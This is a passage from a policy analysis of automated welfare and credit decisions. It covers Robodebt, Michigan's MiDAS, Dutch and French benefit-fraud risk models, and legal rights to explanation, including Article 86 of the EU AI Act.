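| Ms H | A$5,874.53 | zero | The tax data showed a full year with an employer she had left in November |
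| Mr S | A$3,777.43 | zero | He confirmed a correct yearly total |
| Ms G | A$2,914.20 | A$610.07 | The letters went to an online account she had set up only for health services |
| Ms D | A$2,203.24 | A$332.21 | She had payslips but could not work out how to enter fortnightly earnings |
| Ms B | A$1,441.64 | A$267.51 | The letters went to her parents' address while she was overseas |

These cases come from people who complained, so they can't be used to estimate how often the system was wrong, but they show how little the notices helped. Ms D asked for a reassessment online and received a text message at 2 a.m. the next day upholding the debt. Even after a specialist cut the debt by 85 percent, she did not understand how it had arisen.

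The department could easily have written a better letter, telling the woman in the example that it was assuming she had earned A$1,000 between 6 and 19 March, while she was on benefits, and asking if that was right. She would have seen the mistake immediately. Here an explanation could have let people correct errors in their records, as the US Senate committee hoped in 1976.

### Who had to prove what

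The department would still have expected a person who saw the mistake to disprove it. It was asking about jobs going back to 2010, but the tax office required people with simple tax affairs to keep records for only two years. Ms H's former employer had changed hands several times. She said staff told her that she could do nothing without payslips and a certificate from that employer, and that contacting the business was her responsibility. The department had the legal power to demand the payroll records itself but had decided not to use it.

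Before claiming a debt, the law required the department to be satisfied that the person had been overpaid in the fortnight concerned. The lawyer Joel Townsend, quoted in LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*, explained that nobody can be satisfied about a past fortnight by averaging a yearly figure. If the recipient did not reply, the department learned nothing more about her earnings, but it treated her silence as confirmation and could then take the money from her tax refund or send debt collectors after her.

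### Why clearer letters did not end the scheme

Glenn recommended in April 2017 that the department tell people about averaging and warn them that it could be less accurate than using actual earnings. He also wanted the department to help people obtain evidence. But he accepted that the debts were accurate on the information available when the department made its decisions. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the Ombudsman also concluded that the system complied with the law. The department agreed to all eight of his recommendations, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) later found "significant progress" on them. Seven months after that finding, the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was invalid.

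The Ombudsman had treated a lack of evidence largely as a problem of communication. The welfare department had carried out about 220,000 reviews before 2017 and began about 929,000 more under the next two versions of the scheme, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). Roughly four-fifths of the reviews therefore took place after the letters began to improve. The welfare department continued to average income throughout these later reviews, although some recipients may have avoided a false debt because they understood the letter better.

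People with the power to stop the scheme had no difficulty understanding it. In 2014 a government lawyer advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Ministers approved the scheme in 2015 on the basis of a paper that did not mention averaging and stated that the department would not change how it assessed income. By the end of May 2017, the tribunal had rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in about 29 decisions. The government did not change the method or appeal to a court, whose ruling could have settled the question for everyone. Each tribunal ruling covered only the debt of the person who had brought the case, and the department continued to send letters to others.

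The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in March 2026 that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the proposal for ministers, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation. The commission did not refer either official for prosecution because key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial.

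On 27 November 2019, in *Amato v Commonwealth*, the government agreed to a declaration that a debt based on averaging was invalid. In the class action that followed, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It promised to refund that money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid another A$112 million to settle the case. Some people who wrote to the court described thoughts of suicide, and one mother wrote that her son had killed himself after receiving a demand.

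Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, cites higher counts of 794,000 debts and 526,000 people. He also reports that in June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, after the people affected appealed against the size of the first settlement.

In 2021 the judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. But in July 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" and found dishonesty and collusion to hide its lack of a legal basis, according to the Attorney-General's Department. It also found that by early 2017 it was apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, and that the Ombudsman, the tribunal and the privacy regulator had all failed to stop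 it.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system compared claims with the wages that employers reported each quarter and, in many cases, spread those wages evenly over the quarter's weeks. Suppose a man earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost his job. MiDAS would record $500 in wages for each of the 13 weeks, so he would seem to have hidden income in all eight weeks of his claim.

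The Australian system claimed a debt at this point, but MiDAS went on to decide whether the person had committed fraud. It sent a questionnaire that included a question about whether the claimant had intentionally given false information. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended. If someone did not answer within ten days, MiDAS could automatically find that they had committed fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds. In its notices, the agency accused people of misleading it but did not give the facts behind the accusation.

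The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in 2015 and later reviewed its past cases. It found no fraud in 93 percent of the first 22,427 decisions it reviewed that MiDAS had made alone, and in 85 percent once it had reviewed about 40,000. It also overturned 44 percent of about 22,600 fraud findings that involved staff. Some of the people wrongly found to have committed fraud may still have been overpaid by mistake. But the 44 percent reversal rate is a reason not to assume that a human reviewer will correct a bad method.

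Claimants waited years for compensation. They sued the state in 2015, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, but the Michigan Supreme Court only ruled in July 2022 that they could seek damages for the violation of their right to due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to be heard before the state takes someone's property. Later that year, the state agreed to pay $20 million. In a separate case in 2019, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal appeals court allowed claims against individual agency officials to proceed.

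### What an explanation could have exposed

An honest explanation would have dealt with some of these failures and left others untouched.

| Failure | Would a clear explanation have exposed it? | What else people needed |
|---|---|---|
| A false assumption about someone's earnings | Yes, usually at once | A practical way to correct it |
| A finding of fraud without evidence of intent | Yes | A hearing before any penalty |
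| No legal basis for averaging | Only to someone who knew the law | A ruling that applied to every debt |
| Recipients having to disprove the debt | Yes, but they would still have had to disprove it | A duty on the agency to obtain the records |
| Notices sent to old addresses and unused accounts | No | Confirmation that the person had received them |

A learned model would make the first of these harder to expose. Suppose a benefits agency trains a model on past cases to estimate the chance that someone was overpaid, and claims a debt whenever the estimate is above 90 percent. Even if the estimates are accurate, up to a tenth of the debts could be false. The agency tells the woman in the example that her score was high because she had changed jobs, worked in an industry with irregular hours and reported no income for six months. Every reason is true and the explanation may be faithful to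 the model, but none of it is about what she earned in March. She could have disproved the averaged A$1,000 with a bank statement, but no document would disprove the claim that her record resembles those of people who were overpaid.

The legal objection carries over to a learned model much better. A tribunal doesn't need to understand the model to ask what evidence the agency has of this woman's earnings in a given fortnight. A resemblance to other people's records is arguably weaker evidence than her own yearly total, which the courts have already rejected. The agency could still use the score to decide whose payroll records to request, as long as it based the debt on those records.

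An agency can also check a sample of debts in the same way whether they came from a division by 26 or from a thousand decision trees. It can take a few hundred, obtain the payroll records and see how many are right. The department's 2014 analysis was a check of this kind, and its results were a clear warning. Requiring an agency to pass such a test before raising debts would have protected people from Robodebt better than any wording in a letter.

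However, these safeguards work because a debt depends on facts about the past, which records such as payslips can show. When an agency decides how much support a disabled person needs, it makes a judgement that no such record can settle, and the person can hardly dispute that judgement without knowing what it was based on. A right to an explanation therefore matters most in decisions of that kind.

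Carney tests Australia's reforms by imagining two future schemes, one that repeats Robodebt's faults but is lawful and one that uses a sophisticated learned model. He doubts either would have ended under the old safeguards without a change of government. He thinks the reforms have restored adequate ways to correct individual errors but done too little about faults that affect everyone in a system. The workings of a new scheme could still be secret.

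### Australia's unfinished reforms

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services (Recommendation 17.1). It said that people affected by automated decisions should have a clear path to review, departments should explain the process in plain language on their websites, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. It also recommended that the government consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decisions (Recommendation 17.2).

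Publishing the rules would have exposed Robodebt, because any expert who read them would have noticed the averaging. Experts would also need to run a learned model on test cases and compare its results with real outcomes, which is closer to the audit in recommendation 17.2. Neither recommendation would require an agency to tell a person how it had decided her case.

In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 of the inquiry's recommendations, some only in principle, and committed to a legal framework for automated decisions. It has made most of the changes to tribunals and other oversight bodies, according to Carney, but the framework does not yet exist. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that in 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing it. The article also describes research that the information regulator published in January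 2026 on 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed on their websites that they did so, and none published a policy on how they used automation.

Automation has spread to decisions that require more judgement. Since November 2025, a compulsory tool has used assessors' data to set funding levels for older people's care. Assessors could not override results they thought were wrong. The department received 834 requests for internal review, the Ombudsman opened an investigation, and the Senate passed a bill to restore the assessors' judgement. By September 2026 the government had allowed some corrections, but only to "clearly incorrect" results, according to *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), in which the independent MP Kate Chaney announces her own proposal.

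A government bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's support, would go further by letting computer systems make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion and making judgements. Edward Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, and Sarah Sacher criticised the bill in an article for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) while Parliament was debating it in June. They don't object to automating simple calculations, but the bill would allow automated decisions about a person's support needs and remove the ordinary internal review by a more senior officer. The head of the agency could step in instead, but Santow and Sacher note that in immigration cases officials use such powers only in highly exceptional circumstances. Under Robodebt, people at least had a right of review, although the department ignored what the rulings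 implied for everyone else.

Chaney introduced her bill on 7 September 2026. It would require all federal agencies to disclose where they automate decisions, let humans oversee and override high-risk ones, and give people a right to fast review. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that the bill is meant to carry out recommendations 17.1 and 17.2, which Chaney says the government accepted but has not implemented. As a private member's bill, it has little chance of becoming law without government support.

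The only general duty with a fixed starting date comes from 2024 amendments to the Privacy Act. From 10 December 2026, government agencies and most larger businesses must state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use to make decisions that could significantly affect people. They must also list the kinds of decisions that programs make alone, and those in which a program does something substantially and directly related to the decision. This duty would have required the department behind Robodebt to disclose that it used tax records to calculate debts automatically, but not to mention averaging or tell Ms H why it thought she owed A$5,874.53.

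## Learned risk scores that select people for investigation

The Robodebt and MiDAS systems calculated debts. Other welfare agencies use a learned model earlier in the process, to score people by how likely their claims are to be wrong. Officials investigate the people with the highest scores and decide whether to reduce, stop or reclaim the benefit. People can challenge that decision, and the agency must normally give reasons for it. But those are the official's reasons, such as undeclared income, and the agency may never mention the score.

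Suppose an agency pays benefits to two groups of 1,000 people each, and 100 people in each group have failed to report some income. A model selects 200 people from the first group and 50 from the second for investigation, and within each group it does no better than chance. The investigators find unreported income for 20 people in the first group and 5 in the second. All 25 get a letter that accurately states what they failed to report. None of them can tell from the letter that people in the first group were four times as likely to lose money for the same mistake. The other 225 people are investigated although they did nothing wrong, and they get no reasons because the agency made no decision against them.

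The tests for credit notices would not reveal this problem, since every letter is true.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It pays the benefit in advance and works out the exact entitlement afterwards. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the administration began scoring applications with a "risk classification model" in 2013. Developers built the model by comparing correct past applications with incorrect ones. It contained several dozen risk factors, each worth one or more points, which were added up to give the applicant's risk score. The administration automatically approved applications with low scores and sent those with the highest scores to officials. It also suspended payments to the families it selected.

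One of the factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch citizenship got higher scores. The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. This claim is hard to accept because the model treated people differently according to whether they were Dutch.

The officials who reviewed an application knew that it had a high score but not why. The model's complexity was probably not the reason, since it added up points, much as a scorecard does, and the administration could have listed the factors that contributed most. The model changed as it learned from new cases, but the administration could have saved each version and its points. Parents knew even less. When they asked which information was wrong or which document was missing, the administration consistently refused to tell them.

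The recovery rules turned small errors into large debts. Suppose a low-income family had childcare costs of €15,000 a year. The benefit covered up to 96 percent, or €14,400, and the parents had to pay the other €600. If they paid only €500, the administration could reclaim the whole €14,400. If an official had also labelled them as fraudsters, and they had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, they automatically counted as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence and lost the right to repay in instalments.

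The model, the rules and the officials each caused a different part of the harm. If the administration had chosen the same number of families at random, the recovery rules would still have ruined many of them, but people without Dutch citizenship would not have been selected at a higher rate. If it had kept the model but reclaimed only amounts in proportion to the error, the family in the example would have owed about €100. Families without Dutch citizenship would still have faced more checks and gone without payments during them.

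Officials also discriminated without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. The administration had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to pursue weak accusations.

An explanation of the scores could therefore have exposed the use of citizenship, but it would not have reduced anyone's debt. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. By that June, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 in compensation. Nobody knows exactly how many families the scandal affected, and it is unclear how many of them the model selected and how many came to officials' attention in other ways.

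### SyRI and the secret risk report

A Dutch court had already ruled on the secrecy of a different system. SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, let public bodies combine work, tax, property, housing and other records to look for fraud. If the combined records looked suspicious enough, the responsible minister issued a risk report marking the person as worth investigating. Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two authors challenged the legislation. In The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judges found that the legislation violated the right to respect for private life.

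The government did not have to tell people that it had issued a risk report about them. It announced each SyRI project in the official gazette, and people could ask whether they were named in the register of reports, but they would have needed some reason to suspect that they were. Someone might learn of a report if an investigation followed, though even then the government did not automatically inform people. A report could stay in the register for two years, and the police and prosecutors could request it.

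In court, the State said that SyRI gave points for each risk indicator, with more points for unlikely circumstances, and excluded anyone who scored below a cut-off. It called SyRI a simple decision tree and denied that the system learned from data. But it did not disclose the indicators or the model, so the judges could not check this description. They found it difficult to see how anyone could defend themselves against a risk report. They were also concerned that people the system had cleared could not find out whether the government had used their data properly.

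The judges also saw a risk of discrimination. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The system might have linked fraud to poverty or a migration background without anyone intending it, and nobody outside the government could tell whether it had.

The judges accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a pressing need and that agencies may use risk profiles, but they objected to the combination of very broad data, a secret model and no independent review before each project. They left open whether full disclosure was necessary, since other legal safeguards might have made up for the secrecy.

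In the SyRI case, the Hague District Court did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under the GDPR, but found that it significantly affected a person's private life. The 2023 SCHUFA ruling makes it easier to argue that a score is itself the decision if officials rely on it heavily. That argument would be strongest where selection alone stops the payments, as it did with childcare benefits, and weakest where an official examines the case afresh.

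As far as the judges could tell, SyRI was not a learned model, so the gap between selection and decision does not depend on using one. A learned model makes the gap harder to close, because people who are shown the model still cannot tell why it selected them.

### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

Journalists got much more access to a learned model in Rotterdam. From 2017 to 2021, the city used the model to help choose which of its about 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. After nearly two years of requests and negotiations, the city gave the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports the code and the trained model but refused to release the training data. It then accidentally disclosed some of those data in a file of charts. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes the findings.

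The model consisted of 500 boosted decision trees and used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, relationships and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. About 20 inputs concerned language. The city ranked everyone by score and referred those at the top for investigation, about 1,000 people a year on average. Some had to provide documents. Investigators searched the homes of others and reportedly counted toothbrushes.

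The journalists isolated the effect of an input by making two copies of the data that differed only in that input. For gender, they listed everyone as a man in one copy and as a woman in the other, ran the model on both, and counted how many people in each scored above the threshold for the riskiest tenth.

| Comparison | Times as likely to be flagged | Other inputs held equal? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor Dutch, compared with good Dutch | 2.2 | Yes |
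| Women, compared with men | 1.25 | Yes |
| People struggling financially, compared with others | More than 2 | No |
| A migrant mother, compared with a single Dutch man | More than 5 | Yes, apart from the traits that define each profile |

Age affected the risk score most, and younger people scored higher. The model learned this pattern from very few young people. The training data contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of the same total size would have had about 880.

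The tests show what raised the scores but not whether the model was wrong more often about some groups. Braun and colleagues could not check this because the city withheld information on which people had actually broken the rules. If people in some groups did make more errors, an accurate model would flag those groups more often. The training data also came partly from anonymous tips and from campaigns aimed at particular groups, so recorded errors may reflect where officials had looked. Some of the invented records were also unrealistic, such as one for a person over 60 with a small child.

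The city's own evaluation found the model only 50 percent more accurate than choosing people at random, and random checks had found some kind of violation in about 21 percent of recipients. If "50 percent more accurate" means that the share of investigations finding a violation was 50 percent higher, about 32 of every 100 people flagged had broken a rule and 68 had not.

Rotterdam paused the model in 2021 after auditors found that people could not tell whether it had flagged them, according to WIRED. The city said its own tests had also found bias that it could not remove. The code included a script to check whether the model selected some groups too often, but the city confirmed that nobody had used the script.

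A young mother given an accurate explanation of her high score might have learned that the city was investigating her because of her age, her children and a Dutch exam she had not yet passed. This would not have helped her correct an error or lower her score soon, but it would have given her good grounds to complain of discrimination. Even an explanation like this would have failed for some people, because the city had recorded many recipients' language as "0", a code it admitted it did not understand, and the model flagged those people unusually often.

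### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with an interpretable model, an explainable boosting machine. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* follows the project from its first version to the end. The model scored new welfare applications using 15 characteristics, which did not include gender or nationality. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them ending in rejection, and less bias than its caseworkers showed.

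It first had to decide what bias meant. The figures for its first model show why this was difficult.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone in the group | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

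The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. The last suggests the opposite, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. Both patterns can occur together because the share of applications labelled as worth investigating differed between the groups. The table implies it was about 60 percent for non-Dutch applicants and 47 percent for Dutch ones. When those shares differ, an imperfect model generally cannot equalise every measure. Caseworkers had assigned the training labels by a partly subjective standard, so the difference in shares may have reflected their prejudices.

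The city chose the second row as its measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones. The caseworkers had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and appeared less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones.

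The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to the others. Among cases with nothing to investigate, they did the reverse. This almost removed the difference between Western and non-Western applicants, but it widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else.

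From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. The bias changed direction, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. Investigations mostly increased but were hardly more likely than before to find a problem. In November, the city announced that it was shelving the project.

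Interpretability was therefore not enough. The developers could see exactly how each characteristic changed the score, and could have given any applicant an accurate breakdown of their score. But whether a flag is wrong depends on what investigators later find, which nobody can read from the model's curves. The same curves can also produce different biases when a different mix of people applies. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set its threshold too low, which would explain the extra investigations, but it found no simple explanation for the reversal.

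Amsterdam discovered the failure by comparing the model's flags with investigators' findings for each group, and it was willing to stop. Rotterdam could have run some of those checks on its less readable model years earlier. The Amsterdam evidence also has limits. The city ran the journalists' tests on its confidential data and could not reproduce all its earlier results exactly. No caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot, so nobody knows whether they would have done better than the model.

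### The French family benefits algorithm

A challenge to a larger system is pending before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Cnaf, the national family benefits fund, scores recipients to decide whose claims to check. Lighthouse Reports says the fund confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Fifteen organisations challenged the algorithm in October 2024 in *Application instituting proceedings* (2024), which lists the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net as the first claimant.

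Ten more organisations joined the case in January 2026. The claimants report in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (La Quadrature du Net, 2026) that they obtained an internal study from 2025 in which the fund recognised that the algorithm had discriminatory effects. This is their own account, and they have an interest in the case. According to a later filing by La Quadrature du Net (2026), the study covered both the model the fund had used since 2018 and its replacement.

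The fund started using the new model at the beginning of 2026 and published its source code on 15 January. Five days later, as La Quadrature du Net pointed out to the judges, the fund was still arguing in court that the current code should stay secret. Publishing the code did not settle the dispute, because the claimants were challenging a decision from the time of the old model. They asked for the old code on 28 January and had received no answer when they filed their next observations. Anyone the old model selected has the same problem, because the new code cannot show why they were selected.

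The claimants want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, whose answer would apply across Europe. They expected a public hearing in spring 2026, according to the trade union federation Solidaires (2026).

Besides publishing code, Cnaf says it has set up an ethics committee that includes associations of benefit recipients, and adopted a charter on its use of algorithms. Notes from the committee's working group, published by Cnaf (2025), warn of a high risk of litigation over such models across Europe and predict that a debate about random checks will be hard to avoid. Cnaf also reports that it detected €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million in 2024, through 29.2 million checks of all kinds. Those totals do not show what the model contributed or what random checks would have found.

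### What could close the gap

The most direct remedy is to tell people why the agency selected them. After an investigation, the agency could send the person a letter explaining that a model had ranked their file among the riskiest tenth, listing the main factors and reporting what the investigator found. It should also send this letter to people it cleared, who would otherwise hear nothing. Amnesty International recommends giving people meaningful information about such decisions, regardless of how much humans were involved.

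This duty should cover selection by any method. On 12 November 2026, La Quadrature du Net (2026) announced a lawsuit over agreements that let French police and welfare bodies exchange information. A year earlier, it had revealed that benefits offices were checking people at the request of the police. If the duty applied only to algorithms, a person the police had singled out would learn nothing from it.

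Individual letters still would not reveal a pattern, but a public register helps outsiders find the systems that might contain one. The Dutch national Algorithm Register's entry on Amsterdam's model, *Researchworthiness*, gives the model's purpose, lists the impact assessments and marks it as out of use. But registration is voluntary and the register is incomplete, according to *Principes voor profilering* (2026) by the Dutch state commission against discrimination and racism (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme). People also cannot learn from a register entry whether the system selected them.

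Auditors need access to the model and to the outcomes of investigations. The journalists contacted dozens of cities, but only Rotterdam handed over its model, training code and data, and it released the data partly by mistake. Amsterdam's arrangement is easier to copy, because outsiders designed the tests and the city returned only totals for each group. This protects applicants' privacy, but the auditors have to trust the city's figures unless someone independent can inspect the records.

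The Dutch commission would go further and end the government's current data-driven profiling. It recommends random checks, or checks on everybody where possible, and says that agencies often lack evidence that profiling works better. Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired the work, claims in the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026) that research shows random sampling is at least as effective. Rotterdam's figures don't support that claim for the city's own model. On the reading given above, 1,000 random checks would have found about 210 violations, and 1,000 checks chosen by the model about 315. The city would have had to decide whether finding 105 more violations justified investigating people partly because of their age, sex and language.

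Agencies that keep a model can still choose some cases at random. Rotterdam did this, which is how the city knew that about 21 percent of recipients had broken a rule. A random sample shows how often each group makes errors, which past investigations cannot reliably show. The Dutch government (2026) told parliament in July that it would need some time to respond to all the commission's recommendations.

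### The objection that disclosure helps fraudsters

Authorities reply that people will evade checks if they know what triggers them. The Dutch State gave this reason for keeping SyRI's indicators secret, and it has some force. One published example of an indicator was renting several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registering several vehicles within a short time. Someone running an undeclared business who knew this could avoid detection by registering the vehicles in a relative's name.

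The objection that explanations help people game the score is much weaker for the inputs that caused most concern, such as age and Dutch language skills. People cannot change their age to avoid an investigation, and a recipient who passes a Dutch exam to lower her score has done what the city wanted. An agency can also name the main factors without publishing the exact weights or the cut-off, much as US lenders do. Random checks add protection because even a fraudster who knows every indicator cannot be sure of avoiding a check.

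The risk of disclosure also depends on timing, because people can hide evidence if they are warned before an investigation but not if they are told afterwards. Disclosing an old model is safer than disclosing the current one, but it still carries some risk because newer versions can reuse the same inputs. In Rotterdam, 70 percent of the inputs in the 2020–2021 model had also been in the 2017–2018 version.

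The objection is not a good reason to withhold a model from an auditor or a judge who can keep it confidential. In the SyRI case, the State gave the judges nothing they could use to verify its claims, so they could not even confirm that the system was as simple as the State said.

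## General duties or rules written for AI

A legislature that wants people to get better explanations can strengthen a general duty, like the one in US credit law, that applies however an institution makes its decisions. It can also write a separate duty for automated systems, as the EU, Colorado and California have recently done. A general duty may rest on assumptions from when it was written, while a separate duty has to define the systems it covers, and some systems will fall outside that definition.

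### What a neutral duty does well

A rule can be technology-neutral because it treats all methods alike, or because it doesn't need rewriting when methods change. The US duty to give reasons for refusing credit does fairly well on both counts. A lender owes the same notice whether the refusal came from an officer, a scorecard or a boosted-tree model, and the duty has lasted fifty years. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was billed as the country's first "comprehensive AI law", according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), but the state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, amid worries about overregulation. The cause was political rather than technological, but a law that singles out a contested technology is an easier political target.

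A technology-neutral duty also leaves fewer loopholes. The EU's AI Act covers a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Robodebt applied a rule that people had written in full, so it probably did not infer in this sense, and a right limited to AI would not have covered it.

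Colorado's new definition, in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), is broader. It covers any technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce output that helps someone make a decision about a person. That seems to include income averaging, though an agency might try to rely on the law's exclusion for calculators. The law also excludes activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention, and an agency with a risk model like Rotterdam's could argue that this exclusion applies.

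The GDPR similarly limits its rules on automated decisions to those that are "solely automated", which gives organisations an incentive to add a nominal reviewer. A US lender can't avoid its duty to give reasons this way, because the duty applies with or without a reviewer.

Finally, a neutral duty puts the burden on the institution that chose the model. Complying costs a lender more if it uses a boosted-tree model than if it uses a scorecard, which seems fair because the lender expects to profit from that choice.

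### Five assumptions from the scorecard era

Critics of technology-neutral duties reply that a rule can depend on a technology without naming it. Five assumptions in the existing duties can be tested against the evidence on learned models.

| Assumption | Where it appears | Does it hold for learned models? |
|---|---|---|
| Factors act separately | Comment 5 compares points factor by factor | No, unless the developer builds the model to be additive |
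| Factors have everyday names | A US lender must name the factors it scored | Usually for entries in a credit file, but not for unnamed numbers compressed from bank transactions |
| A few reasons suffice | Comment 1 advises against giving more than four | Often not, because the model may spread the shortfall over dozens of inputs |
| There is one identifiable decision | The duties begin with a refusal or another decision | Often not, because a score may settle the outcome before an official decides anything |
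| The decider knows the logic | The duties require it to state its reasons | No, although it can often calculate reasons afterwards |

Some of these assumptions were doubtful before machine learning. Taylor's applicant with eight reasons for her refusal was assessed with an ordinary scorecard, and lenders were buying scores from credit agencies long before they used boosted trees. Learned models make these problems worse, and they also undermine the assumption that factors are separate in a new way.

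The subtraction method and the advice about four reasons are in the official comments on Regulation B, which the CFPB can revise without asking Congress. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons doesn't depend on either, so a drafter can keep the duty and replace the outdated instructions.

The assumption that there is a single decision is harder to fix, because it determines when the duty begins. Better comments on how to calculate reasons would not help a parent whose file a model selected for investigation. The legislature would have to extend the duty to cover the selection of files.

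A general duty to explain decisions can work even when the decider doesn't know how its model reached them, because the duty can require it to find out. But a lender that bought its model may need the vendor's help, and the US credit duty does not require vendors to give it. A law written for automated systems can add that requirement.

### What Article 86 of the AI Act offers

Article 86 gives a right to an explanation to anyone affected by certain decisions based on an AI system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They request the explanation from the deployer, the organisation using the system, rather than from the company that built it.

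The right covers systems in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, except those in critical infrastructure such as power and water supply. The list includes recruitment, education, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and migration. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

Article 86's main advance on the GDPR is that the decision need only be made "on the basis of" the system's output. Suppose 200 people apply for a job in Madrid. A tool ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 20 applications and interviews five people. An applicant ranked 140th may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR if the employer can show that the recruiter really made the decision. Under Article 86, the employer would have to explain that the tool ranked the applications and that nobody read hers.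 That is useful even without a list of factors, because it shows her at what stage she was rejected.

It is less clear how much she would learn about the ranking itself. Article 86 does not define "main elements", and unlike the GDPR, it does not require information about the "logic involved". An employer might say that the main element was her low rank. Regulation B forbids US lenders from giving a similar explanation, that an applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. A court could read Article 86 as requiring more, since an explanation that gives only the rank is hardly meaningful.

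Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation, so an applicant refused by a fully automated credit system would still rely on the GDPR. National or EU law can also create exceptions.

### Whether anyone can use Article 86 yet

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in Annex III, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. On a literal reading, the delay does not affect Article 86, so its right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. The delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) also describes the delay as limited to Chapter III. Amended Article 113 still applies the Act in general from 2 August 2026, which was also the original date for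 Article 86 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*.

However, an organisation that wants to refuse a request has two good arguments. One is that no Annex III system counts as high-risk yet. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are among the postponed sections (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). The person making the request could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, so the uses it covers are already clear.

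The stronger argument relies on Article 111(2). Under that provision, the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the Chapter III date of 2 December 2027 only if the system's design changes significantly from that date onwards. Any system that makes a decision today is in use before that date. Read literally, the provision exempts its deployer from the whole Act, including Article 86, except for the banned practices.

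The exemption's wording is "this Regulation", which includes Article 86, although it may be sensible to read its purpose as limited to the technical requirements on high-risk systems. So although Article 86 formally applies already, someone refused a job or a loan before December 2027 cannot count on using it. She has a better basis for her request in the GDPR or, for consumer credit, in the new right in the Consumer Credit Directive if her country has put it into effect.

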